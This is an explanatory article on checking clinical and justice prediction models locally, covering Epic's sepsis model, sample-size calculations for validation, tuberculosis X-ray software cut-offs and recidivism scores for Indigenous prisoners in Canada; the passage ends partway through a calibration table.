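Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis in time. In 2018 Epic released a sepsis prediction model that scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record, with the weights kept small to avoid fitting chance patterns.

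Epic reported in its documents that its sepsis prediction model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they called its first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (interval 0.62 to 0.64).

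Michigan's hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, a cut-off within Epic's suggested range. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. Positive predictive value was 12%, so doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics promptly, so the hospital got about 38 alerts for each patient whose care an alert might have improved.

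Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before use, and that a cut-off of 6 suited a team that wanted to flag many patients. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC would not have changed.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh gave two reasons for the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and what his team found. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed that way predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, and it can score well by detecting signs that they already suspect it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the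 one US health agencies use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients. The AI ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. With that many patients, chance can't explain a gap of that size. A hospital planning its own check therefore has to decide which scores come early enough to be useful, as well as how many patients to include.

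*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations at other hospitals with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version replaces the fixed formula with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and is trained on each hospital's past patients. It also replaces billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

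Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four US health systems, on 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of them with sepsis. It outperformed the old version at every site. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model flagged 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that flags 60% of cases | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out | Flagged, counting those left out |
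|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count arrives, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. These excluded cases are like the ungradable photographs in retinal screening. The last column includes them as missed cases.

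If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and it would have had to test its own patients to learn the exact share. The model did worse at the two systems with only specialist referral hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that patients there more often develop sepsis during a long, complicated stay, when it is harder to predict.

All four systems had trained the model on their own records before using it, so the results do not show how well it works without local training. A small hospital with few past sepsis cases has little data to train it on. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

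### How many hospitals test the models they buy

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 71% had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy on local data, up from 63% a year earlier. Another 11% had evaluated some or a few, and 15% did not know.

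Small and isolated hospitals were less likely to have evaluated all or most of their models. The share was 76% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 41% among independent hospitals. Over a year, it had risen by ten percentage points for system members and fallen by three for independent hospitals. Among critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are at least 35 miles from the next hospital, the share was 59%, compared with 74% among other hospitals.

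These figures probably overstate how often hospitals test models on their own patients. The survey asked about evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model in a city. Only about half of hospitals responded. The survey also did not ask how many patients a test included, so a test on 40 people counts the same as one on 40,000.

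### Choosing the number of patients

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, object to the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 events. The same number of events can give precise results for one model and imprecise results for another, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They recommend choosing an acceptable width for the 95% confidence interval of each performance measure, calculating how many patients each width requires, and recruiting the largest of those numbers.

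The calculation is simplest for the observed/expected ratio. Suppose that *n* patients take part and that a proportion *p* of them will have the outcome. The expected number of events is the sum of the predicted risks, which the researchers treat as fixed, so only the observed number varies by chance. The observed proportion has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. On a logarithmic scale, a small error in a proportion becomes that error divided by *p*, so the variance is divided by *p*²:

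$$SE^2=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\times\frac{1}{p^2}=\frac{1-p}{np}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad n=\frac{1-p}{p\times SE^2}$$

*SE* is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. If the ratio is 1, its 95% confidence interval runs from e^(−1.96 *SE*) to e^(1.96 *SE*).

Riley and colleagues apply this to the ISARIC 4C deterioration model, the British covid-19 model that its developers had tested region by region. The model needed a new check because vaccines had changed who was falling ill. About 43% of the patients in the original data had deteriorated, and the researchers accepted an interval 0.22 wide for the ratio, from 0.90 to 1.12. This corresponds to an *SE* of 0.056, or an error of about five percentage points in the average risk. The formula gives 0.57/(0.43 × 0.056²), or 423 patients. The software command printed in their paper uses a width of 0.12, which would require about 1,400 patients,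 so anyone who reuses it would need to change that number.

For the AUC, they use a standard formula in which *C* is the AUC that the researchers expect:

$$SE(C)=\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)\left[1+\left(\frac{n}{2}-1\right)\left(\frac{1-C}{2-C}+\frac{C}{1+C}\right)\right]}{n^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

If the expected AUC is 0.77 and the target confidence interval is 0.1 wide, a computer finds the sample size by increasing *n* until the standard error is small enough, which happens at 347 patients.

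The calibration slope needs the most patients. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, set out the formula, which for a well-calibrated model simplifies to

$$n=\frac{1}{SE^2\times \bar{w}\times V}$$

A patient with predicted risk *r* has weight *r*(1 − *r*). The average weight is $\bar{w}$, and *V* is the variance of the log-odds of the predicted risks, calculated using these weights. Riley and colleagues approximated the distribution of predicted risks in the original data with a standard curve, for which $\bar{w}$ is 0.1852 and *V* is 0.9716. For a width of 0.3, the *SE* is 0.0765, and the formula gives 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate.

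The formula includes *V* because a slope is hard to estimate from points that are bunched together. When patients have similar risks, *V* is small and the required number grows. A small community whose patients resemble one another may therefore need more than 949 people to check the slope, even though it has fewer patients available.

The table gives the four requirements, and its last column gives the width of the interval that 60 patients would produce. Standardised net benefit is net benefit divided by the proportion of patients with the outcome, so a perfect model scores 1.

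| Measure | Target width | Patients needed | Events among them | Width with 60 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 | 0.59 |
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 | 0.24 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 | 1.19 |
| Standardised net benefit, acting at 30% risk | 0.20 | 407 | 175 | 0.52 |

The new check needs 949 patients, or 999 if 5% of them will have missing data. Under the rule of thumb, 233 patients would have been enough for 100 events, or 466 for 200. To see how much the extra patients help, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of each size, all with a perfectly calibrated model, and plotted the observed risk against the predicted risk. With 949 patients, the curves mostly lay within a band 5 to 15 percentage points wide. With 233, the band was 20 to 25 points wide, so an accurate model could easily look poor. Increasing the sample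 to 2,137 patients narrowed the band only to between 5 and 10 points, so they thought the larger sample was hard to justify.

The widths are a matter of judgement and have to suit the outcome. At Michigan, 6.6% of stays involved sepsis, and at that rate a width of 0.22 for the ratio would take about 4,500 stays. But an error of 12% in a risk of 6.6% is less than one percentage point, and a hospital might accept a larger error. A width of 0.5 would take about 900 stays.

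The formulas also need guesses about the new population, including its event rate and spread of risks. Riley and colleagues suggest taking these from the study that developed the model, which is reasonable for similar patients but unreliable for a group the developers never sampled. When nothing is known, they recommend a small pilot study, whose patients can count towards the final total.

### A community that can supply 60 patients

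Suppose a community can supply only 60 patients, with the same event rate of 43%, so that about 26 of them deteriorate. The standard error of the log ratio is √(0.57/(0.43 × 60)), or 0.149. Even if the model predicts exactly the right number of events, the interval for the observed/expected ratio will run from about 0.75 to 1.34. The model's average prediction of 43% would then be compatible with a true risk anywhere from 32% to 58%.

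The other measures are also imprecise. An observed AUC of 0.77 would have an interval from 0.65 to 0.89, and an observed slope of 1 would have an interval from 0.40 to 1.60. The slope's interval includes 0.72, the value that revealed the heart attack model's overestimates for its sickest patients.

A check on 60 patients can still reveal a gross failure. If the model predicted that 26 would deteriorate and only 10 did, the ratio of observed to predicted cases would be 0.39, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.68. The community would know that the predicted risks were much too high. It could then lower everyone's predicted risk by a common amount, although the size of that correction would be as uncertain as the ratio. It would have too few patients to responsibly estimate a new slope as well.

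### When the whole population is smaller than the sample

Sixty may be everyone in the community who was admitted with the disease that year, so recruiting harder will not help. Statisticians have a formula for samples that take in much of a population. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where *N* is the size of the population and *n* the size of the sample. When the sample includes everyone, the correction is zero and the uncertainty disappears.

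The finite population correction is right for a question about past patients. If a hospital wants to know how many of last year's 500 patients the model misclassified, reviewing 200 of their records lets it narrow the interval by about 22%, and reviewing all 500 removes the sampling uncertainty.

A community deciding whether to use a model wants to know how it will work for next year's patients, who are not in the data. Even if the true risk stays at 43%, the number of patients who deteriorate out of 60 would, by chance, fall between about 18 and 33 in most years. The observed/expected ratio would then range from 0.70 to 1.28 with no change in the model or the community. The uncorrected interval is the right one because this year's 60 patients are a sample from the process that will also produce next year's.

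The community can wait for more patients, but at 60 a year it would take about seven years to reach 423 and almost 16 to reach 949, and by then treatments and the disease may have changed. It can also combine its records with those of other places, as Riley and colleagues suggest for enlarging a validation. Seven communities of the same size would together have about enough patients for the ratio. But the combined figure describes the average community, and the model could still fail badly in one of them. Partial pooling is a compromise that uses the other communities' results without assuming that all the communities are the same.

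Before paying for a study, a hospital can also use the formulas in reverse to work out how precise a result its existing data can give. This would at least keep a community from commissioning a test too imprecise to answer its question. If the likely interval is too wide, a Bayesian or decision-based analysis can help the hospital judge whether to use the model now or collect more data first.

### Repeating the check at every site

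Even a sample of 949 patients would cover only one place over one period. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that hospitals should stop treating external validation as the final test of a model. Researchers often choose validation data because they are available, not because they represent the places that will buy the model. Many models also use information about hospital practices, such as when staff order a test, and these practices differ between hospitals and change over time. Youssef and colleagues would question how a readmission model could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

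Under one proposal, called recurring local validation, each site first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", in which the software records its predictions without showing them to clinicians, and compares the predictions with what happens to the patients. The site uses these data to adjust the model, switches it on, and repeats the check at intervals. The four sites in the Epic study had cut-offs ranging from 14 to 37, which supports testing before use. Repeating the check is supported by the example of EuroSCORE, which came to predict more than twice as many deaths after heart surgery as occurred.

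Silent mode also avoids a problem with later checks, where clinicians who see the predictions may act on them and change the outcomes. A sepsis alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the clinical definition of sepsis, so the alert would make the patient more likely to meet that definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. They could not test the new version silently alongside the old one because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

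The main objection to local checks is their cost, especially for small sites. Hospitals need staff who can run these checks, and doctors at the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, responding to the 2021 Michigan study, argued that health systems must pay for them. They also warned that hospitals may be unable to check complex models, which would put more responsibility on developers. According to Healthcare Dive, hospitals with high operating margins were already more likely to test their models locally. If every hospital had to run its own checks, some small ones might give up useful software and others might run only a token test.

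Youssef and colleagues argue against letting a site without local data rely on a validation in a similar population, because nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and because two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and routines. They recommend a pilot phase instead, and say that even a small amount of local data is valuable.

A pilot gives a small site some data, but not enough for a precise check. If the community with 60 patients a year compared one year's observed/expected ratio with the next, the ratio would have to rise by about half or fall by a third before the change could be distinguished from chance. Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If the model stayed accurate, ten yearly checks using 95% intervals would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Pooling each year's patients with the earlier ones gives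 a more precise estimate. After five years, 300 patients would narrow the interval around a ratio of 1 to 0.88 to 1.14, but the older data would dilute a recent change.

Small sites could share much of the work. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 74% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their records system. That company already holds the predictions and many of the outcomes in one format, so it could run the same calculations for hundreds of hospitals with little extra work. Each hospital would still have to check that its outcomes were recorded correctly. Someone other than the seller should also be able to check the results, because Epic's original figures depended on its own choice of what counted as sepsis and when it began.

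## Tuberculosis X-ray software and the cut-off that has to be set locally

Epic's sepsis model needed a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another to catch the same share of cases. Software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays has the same problem on a larger scale, because health programmes in dozens of countries use the same few products.

Tuberculosis is a curable bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. Health services failed to detect about 3.1 million of the 10.6 million people who fell ill with it in 2022. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease before symptoms appear, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists. Computer-aided detection software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, for signs of tuberculosis. A screening programme chooses a cut-off and asks everyone who scores above it for a sputum sample. A laboratory then tests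 the sample, usually with Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

The score ranks X-rays but is not a probability of tuberculosis. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda using qXR software. Among people who scored between 0.60 and 0.69 and had a valid sputum result, 3.3% had tuberculosis.

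### What the World Health Organization recommends

In 2021 WHO conditionally recommended, on low-certainty evidence, that the software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that its expert group reviewed three independent evaluations of three products. For each evaluation, the group compared human readers' specificity with the software's at the cut-off that found 90% of cases. The results overlapped, so the group judged the software accurate enough to replace human readers.

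That evidence shows that a product can match a radiologist at the right cut-off, but it doesn't establish what that cut-off is. In the same evaluations, WHO found that the accuracy of a given product at a given cut-off varied substantially between settings, so it told programmes to calibrate the cut-off for each product, setting and population.

The recommendation also covers newer products that perform no worse than the original three in external validation. Six products met WHO's standards in June 2025 after an independent assessment by FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by EATG, a European HIV patient group. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, although some makers set a lower age. For example, CAD4TB's maker offered version 7 for children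 as young as four. Programmes that buy an approved product still have to choose a cut-off.

### The same software in Dhaka and South Africa

Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, tested five software products on 23,954 people, nearly all with symptoms, who came to three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had an X-ray and an Xpert test, and 15.3% tested positive. The makers supplied the software free but took no part in the analysis and had not trained their products on these images. The products' AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.91, and at the same sensitivity every product had higher specificity than the three Bangladeshi radiologists.

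*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve products on X-rays from a national tuberculosis survey of the general population in South Africa. The X-rays came from 258 people with confirmed disease and a random sample of 516 without it. Lunit and Nexus did best, with AUCs of about 0.90, and seven others scored between 0.84 and 0.88. At a specificity of 70%, RADIFY, from a South African company, found only 43% of cases, the lowest share of the twelve, so a product developed locally isn't guaranteed to be accurate there.

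Three products took part in both studies in the same version. The table gives the cut-off at which each found about 90% of cases.

| Product | Cut-off, Dhaka | Specificity, Dhaka | Cut-off, South Africa | Specificity, South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR 3 | 0.60 | 74% | 0.18 | 62% |
| CAD4TB 7 (scale 0–100) | 50 | 73% | 3 | 56% |
| Lunit 4.9 | 0.60 | 67% | 0.07 | 68% |

If a South African programme had used Dhaka's CAD4TB cut-off of 50, it would have found 64% of cases instead of 90%. With 258 cases, that gap is too large to be due to chance. It probably arose because surveys find milder disease than clinics do. Of the South African cases, 57% had no symptoms, and their median CAD4TB score was 70, compared with 97 among the cases in Dhaka. Lunit's cut-off also fell, from 0.60 in Dhaka to 0.07 in South Africa, even though its AUC was slightly higher in South Africa (0.90 against 0.89).

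Some makers recommend a cut-off of 0.5. In South Africa, that setting gave Nexus a sensitivity of 89%, Lunit 80%, and ChestEye and XrayAME less than 50%.

A software update can change how a cut-off performs, just as a move to another country can. In preliminary results from the Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, version 6 of CAD4TB found 97% of cases at a cut-off of 50 and spared 30% of people a sputum test. Version 7 at the same cut-off found 90% and spared 52%. Version 7 is the better product, because when each version's cut-off is set to spare 55% of people a test, version 7 finds 88% of cases and version 6 finds 80%. But a programme that updated without changing its cut-off would miss about three times as many cases as before.

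### Groups that a new cut-off does not help

Within each country, the software did worse on some groups. In Dhaka, all five products were less accurate in people over 60 and in people who had previously had tuberculosis, probably because old scars look like active disease. Results in South Africa were similar, although the drop in accuracy among people with earlier tuberculosis was clear for only some products.

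In South Africa, qXR needed a cut-off of 0.14 to find 90% of cases among people with no earlier tuberculosis, and 0.34 among people who had had it before. Specificity at those cut-offs was 66% and 33% respectively. The second cut-off gives the programme the sensitivity it wants, but two-thirds of the people with earlier tuberculosis who no longer have the disease would still have to give sputum.

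HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray. The products generally had lower AUCs in South Africans with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 65 of the cases had HIV, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults with a lasting cough in seven countries. Separate cut-offs evened out much of the variation between countries and groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had had tuberculosis before.

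### Why prevalence changes what a positive result means

Clinics that test people with symptoms usually find tuberculosis in 10% to 20% of them. In community screening, the figure is usually below 5%. Suppose a product has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which are WHO's minimum targets for a test of people with symptoms. If π is the prevalence, the positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.30\,(1-\pi)}$$

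Among 1,000 people at a clinic where prevalence is 10%, the software flags 90 of the 100 cases and 270 of the 900 people without the disease, so its positive predictive value is 90/360, or 25%. Among 1,000 people in a community programme where prevalence is 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 cases and 297 of the other 990 people, so its positive predictive value is 9/306, or 3%. The clinic needs four sputum tests to find a case and the community programme needs 34, although the software has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

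In practice the accuracy would probably change as well. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes a screening programme in rural South Africa that found 99 cases among 9,914 people (1.0%). Of those 99 people, 79% had no symptoms, and a radiologist judged 19 of their X-rays normal.

### A local calibration study, step by step

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a toolkit for programmes that have already decided to use the software. The programme first defines the people it will screen, then recruits every willing person from that group in turn. Different settings, such as a city hospital and a mining town, need separate studies. Everyone recruited has an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the X-ray shows. Analysts then plot the sensitivity and specificity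 at every possible cut-off and choose one that finds enough cases without requiring more sputum tests than the programme can afford.

According to the toolkit, a programme needs 138 people with tuberculosis to estimate an expected sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. That means recruiting 1,380 people where prevalence is 10%, and 27,600 where it is 0.5%. A programme that wants a separate cut-off for people with HIV needs another 138 cases among them. WHO also allows programmes to use stored X-rays from known patients, which is much cheaper. But patients whose X-rays come from a clinic will usually be sicker than people with tuberculosis in the community, and the results from Dhaka and South Africa show how far that difference can move the cut-off.

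Most small communities will have far fewer than 138 cases. In the invented example below, a programme tests 600 people and finds 30 with tuberculosis.

| Cut-off | Cases found, of 30 | False alarms, of 570 | Sputum tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 285 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 28 | 200 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 27 | 171 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 23 | 86 | 4.7 |

A cut-off of 30 finds 27 of the 30 cases, a sensitivity of 90%. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98%, so the cut-off could miss as few as one case in 50 or more than one in four.

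Choosing the cut-off from the same 30 cases also makes it look slightly better than it is. Suppose the programme sets the cut-off at the 27th highest score, so that it finds 27 of the 30 cases, or 90%. The 30 scores divide the scale into 31 gaps, and the next case is equally likely to fall into any of them. Because 27 of those gaps lie above the cut-off, it will find on average 27/31 of future cases, or 87%.

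A programme that must be confident of finding at least 90% of cases needs a lower cut-off. If it uses the score of the lowest-scoring of its 30 cases, the true sensitivity will be below 90% only if none of the 30 came from the lowest-scoring tenth of all cases. The probability of that is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. In the table, this cut-off is about 10 and produces 285 false alarms instead of 171. The extra 114 result from having only 30 cases, and a programme may decide to accept them.

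### When only high scorers get the sputum test

Testing everyone is expensive, so many programmes test only people who score above a provisional cut-off. Cases below it then go uncounted, which makes the software look more sensitive than it is, an error called verification bias.

Suppose a programme screens 2,000 people, tests the 400 who score above 20, and finds 36 cases. Because nobody with a lower score was tested, a cut-off of 20 appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. If the programme also tests a random quarter of the 1,600 low scorers and finds one case, that case represents about four, and the estimated sensitivity is 36/40, or 90%. This design needs 800 sputum tests instead of 2,000, but the estimate is imprecise. One case in 400 is compatible with about 1 to 22 cases among the 1,600, or a sensitivity between 62% and 97%.

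In Uganda, Sung and colleagues tested for tuberculosis only in people who scored at least 0.1, and 83% of participants scored lower. They had to assume how many of the low scorers had the disease. If 1 in 1,000 did, a cut-off of 0.1 had a sensitivity of 90%, and the AUC was 0.92. If 3 in 1,000 did, which is Uganda's estimated national prevalence, sensitivity was 75% and the AUC was 0.83, while specificity barely changed. Testing a random sample of a few thousand low scorers would have replaced much of this assumption with data.

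The South African survey had a similar gap, because it took no sputum from people with no symptoms and a clear X-ray. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues warn that their estimates of sensitivity and specificity are therefore probably both too high. They are likely right about sensitivity, but the specificity estimate is more likely too low. Most of the untested people were healthy and would have had low scores, so including them would have added correct negative results. Sung and colleagues make this point to explain why their specificity was higher than in earlier studies.

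*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that set its cut-off without testing low scorers. It began with a CAD4TB cut-off of 25, which matched the 35% rate at which radiologists had been referring people for sputum tests. It raised the cut-off to 28 after two weeks, when referrals reached 37.5%, and later to 32. Referrals then fell from 32.6% to under 25%, and the share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. This approach keeps the workload manageable and costs almost nothing, but the programme can't tell whether it found less tuberculosis because it missed more cases or because there were fewer cases in the neighbourhood. Giving sputum tests to even a small random share of low scorers would help to distinguish the two.

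### Moving the cut-off, recalibrating and retraining

Moving the cut-off changes who gets a sputum test but not the software's scores. Choosing the cut-off requires enough local people with tuberculosis to estimate sensitivity and enough without it to estimate specificity.

Recalibration changes the risk attached to each score. For a model that already predicts risks, the usual correction is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

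where *a* raises or lowers every risk together and *b* changes their spread. If only prevalence has shifted, so that cases look the same but are rarer, *b* is 1 and *a* follows from the two prevalences. Moving from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, so a risk of 25% becomes 3%, the same fall as in the positive predictive value. This version needs only a good estimate of local prevalence. It would have failed between Dhaka and South Africa, where the cases themselves scored lower. Estimating *a* from local outcomes takes dozens of cases for a rough correction, and estimating *b* well takes hundreds, as the covid-19 model in the previous section did.

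Recalibrating tuberculosis software means fitting a curve from score to probability on local data, because the scores are not themselves probabilities. Sung and colleagues fitted separate curves by age and sex, using several hundred cases. A 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to a score of 0.47 in men under 40 and 0.89 in women aged 40 or over. Cut-offs based on these curves found 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single cut-off with the same specificity, a small gain that needs no extra sputum tests.

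Neither method changes the order in which the software ranks people within a group, so neither can fix the poor specificity in people who have had tuberculosis before. That takes retraining or extra information such as the patient's history, which Qin, Ahmed and colleagues urge makers to add. The makers who disclosed their training data had used between 124,394 and 2.5 million images. A community with 30 cases has too few to both retrain such a model and test it, but it could contribute its X-rays to a larger collection. A retrained model would also need a new cut-off, as version 7 of CAD4TB did.

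## Recidivism scores and Indigenous prisoners in Canada

Prisons and parole boards use scores that predict whether a person will commit another crime. Checking these predictions takes years and depends on police and court records, whereas a tuberculosis score can be checked against a sputum test within days. Indigenous people (First Nations, Inuit and Métis) make up about 4% of Canadian adults but more than 20% of the people in prison or under supervision. Canada's federal prison service, the Correctional Service of Canada, used several recidivism scores on Indigenous prisoners for years without checking that the scores worked for this group. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that this broke the law.

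### The duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, first complained about the prison service's use of the scores in April 2000. His case eventually covered five tools: a psychopathy checklist (PCL-R), two guides to the risk of violence and of sexual violence (VRAG and SORAG), a ten-item score for sexual reoffending (Static-99), and a rating scale for men in sex offender treatment (VRS-SO). The developers had built and tested these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service weighed the results when deciding his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying it was reviewing its tools. At the trial ten years later, the judge found no evidence that it had finished the review.

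Stephen Hart, a psychologist who testified for Ewert, thought the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or severe. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected Ewert's claim because, given this uncertainty, he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that Ewert did not have to prove that the prison service's information about him was wrong. The law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible, so he only had to show that it had failed to take those steps. The service had known since 2000 about concerns over the tools' accuracy for Indigenous prisoners. It had studied other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners,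 but it had done no research on the five in this case, although such research was feasible.

The court did not find the tools invalid. All nine judges rejected Ewert's two claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. One required proof that using the tools had no rational connection to predicting risk, and the other required proof that they overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. Nobody had the data to prove either, although the same lack of evidence had won Ewert his claim under the prison statute. The ruling also left every past decision about him in place, so he would have to challenge those one by one.

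The two dissenting judges read the statute more narrowly. They took "information" to mean facts such as age and criminal record, so in their view the service only had to record the test scores correctly. They thought Ewert should have asked the courts to review particular decisions.

The majority said that to keep using the tools, the service had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and by how much. It might then have to stop using them, or qualify or modify their use. The court did not say how large a difference would be too large.

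The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on developers before a product goes on sale. Under Article 10, the data used to build and test a high-risk system must take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. The high-risk list includes some systems that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for systems on that list until 2 December 2027. A score that a psychologist adds up by hand probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, but the Canadian duty covers any information the prison service uses.

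### Two similar scores with different verdicts

In *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, Lee, Hanson and Blais did the kind of research the court had asked for. They studied Static-99R, a version of Static-99 with revised points for age, and the related Static-2002R. Each adds up points for fixed facts, such as age at release, earlier sexual offences and whether a victim was a stranger. Static-99R has ten items and Static-2002R has fourteen, eight of them shared. Hanson helped write both, but none of the three researchers earns royalties from them.

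The data combine five Canadian samples containing 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White men, all convicted of sexual offences and already identified as high-risk or in need of intensive treatment. The table shows how well each score ranked the men who later reoffended sexually above those who did not, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Score and follow-up | Indigenous men who reoffended | AUC, Indigenous men | AUC, White men |
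|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, 5 years | 97 of 599 | 0.61 (0.55–0.67) | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) |
| Static-99R, 10 years | 90 of 375 | 0.66 (0.60–0.72) | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) |
| Static-2002R, 5 years | 35 of 173 | 0.56 (0.45–0.67) | 0.69 (0.64–0.75) |
| Static-2002R, 10 years | 26 of 101 | 0.61 (0.49–0.74) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |

Static-99R and Static-2002R both ranked Indigenous men less accurately than they ranked White men. Lee and colleagues concluded that the evidence justified using Static-99R on Indigenous men but not Static-2002R, whose confidence intervals for ranking accuracy include 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

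Much of this contrast comes from sample size. Only three of the five samples had Static-2002R scores. For the 173 Indigenous men in those three, Static-99R had AUCs of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.56, and Static-2002R had 0.56, 0.57 and 0.56. Combining the three Static-99R results gives 0.58, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.69, so Static-99R would have failed the same test on these men. It passed because it had two more samples, one of them with 400 men. The data give good reason to doubt Static-2002R, but they don't show that Static-99R is much better.

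Lee and colleagues also checked calibration, which no earlier study had done for these scores in Indigenous men. The makers publish norms, the reoffending rates to expect at each score. The next table gives results from the study's pooled equations for three Static-99R scores. A score of 2 is typical of Canadian men convicted of sexual offences, and the top risk category begins at 6.

| Static-99R score | Norm for high-risk men, 5 years | Indigenous men | White men |
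|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| 6 | 26% | 20% | 17% |
| 8 | 36% | 26% | 28% |

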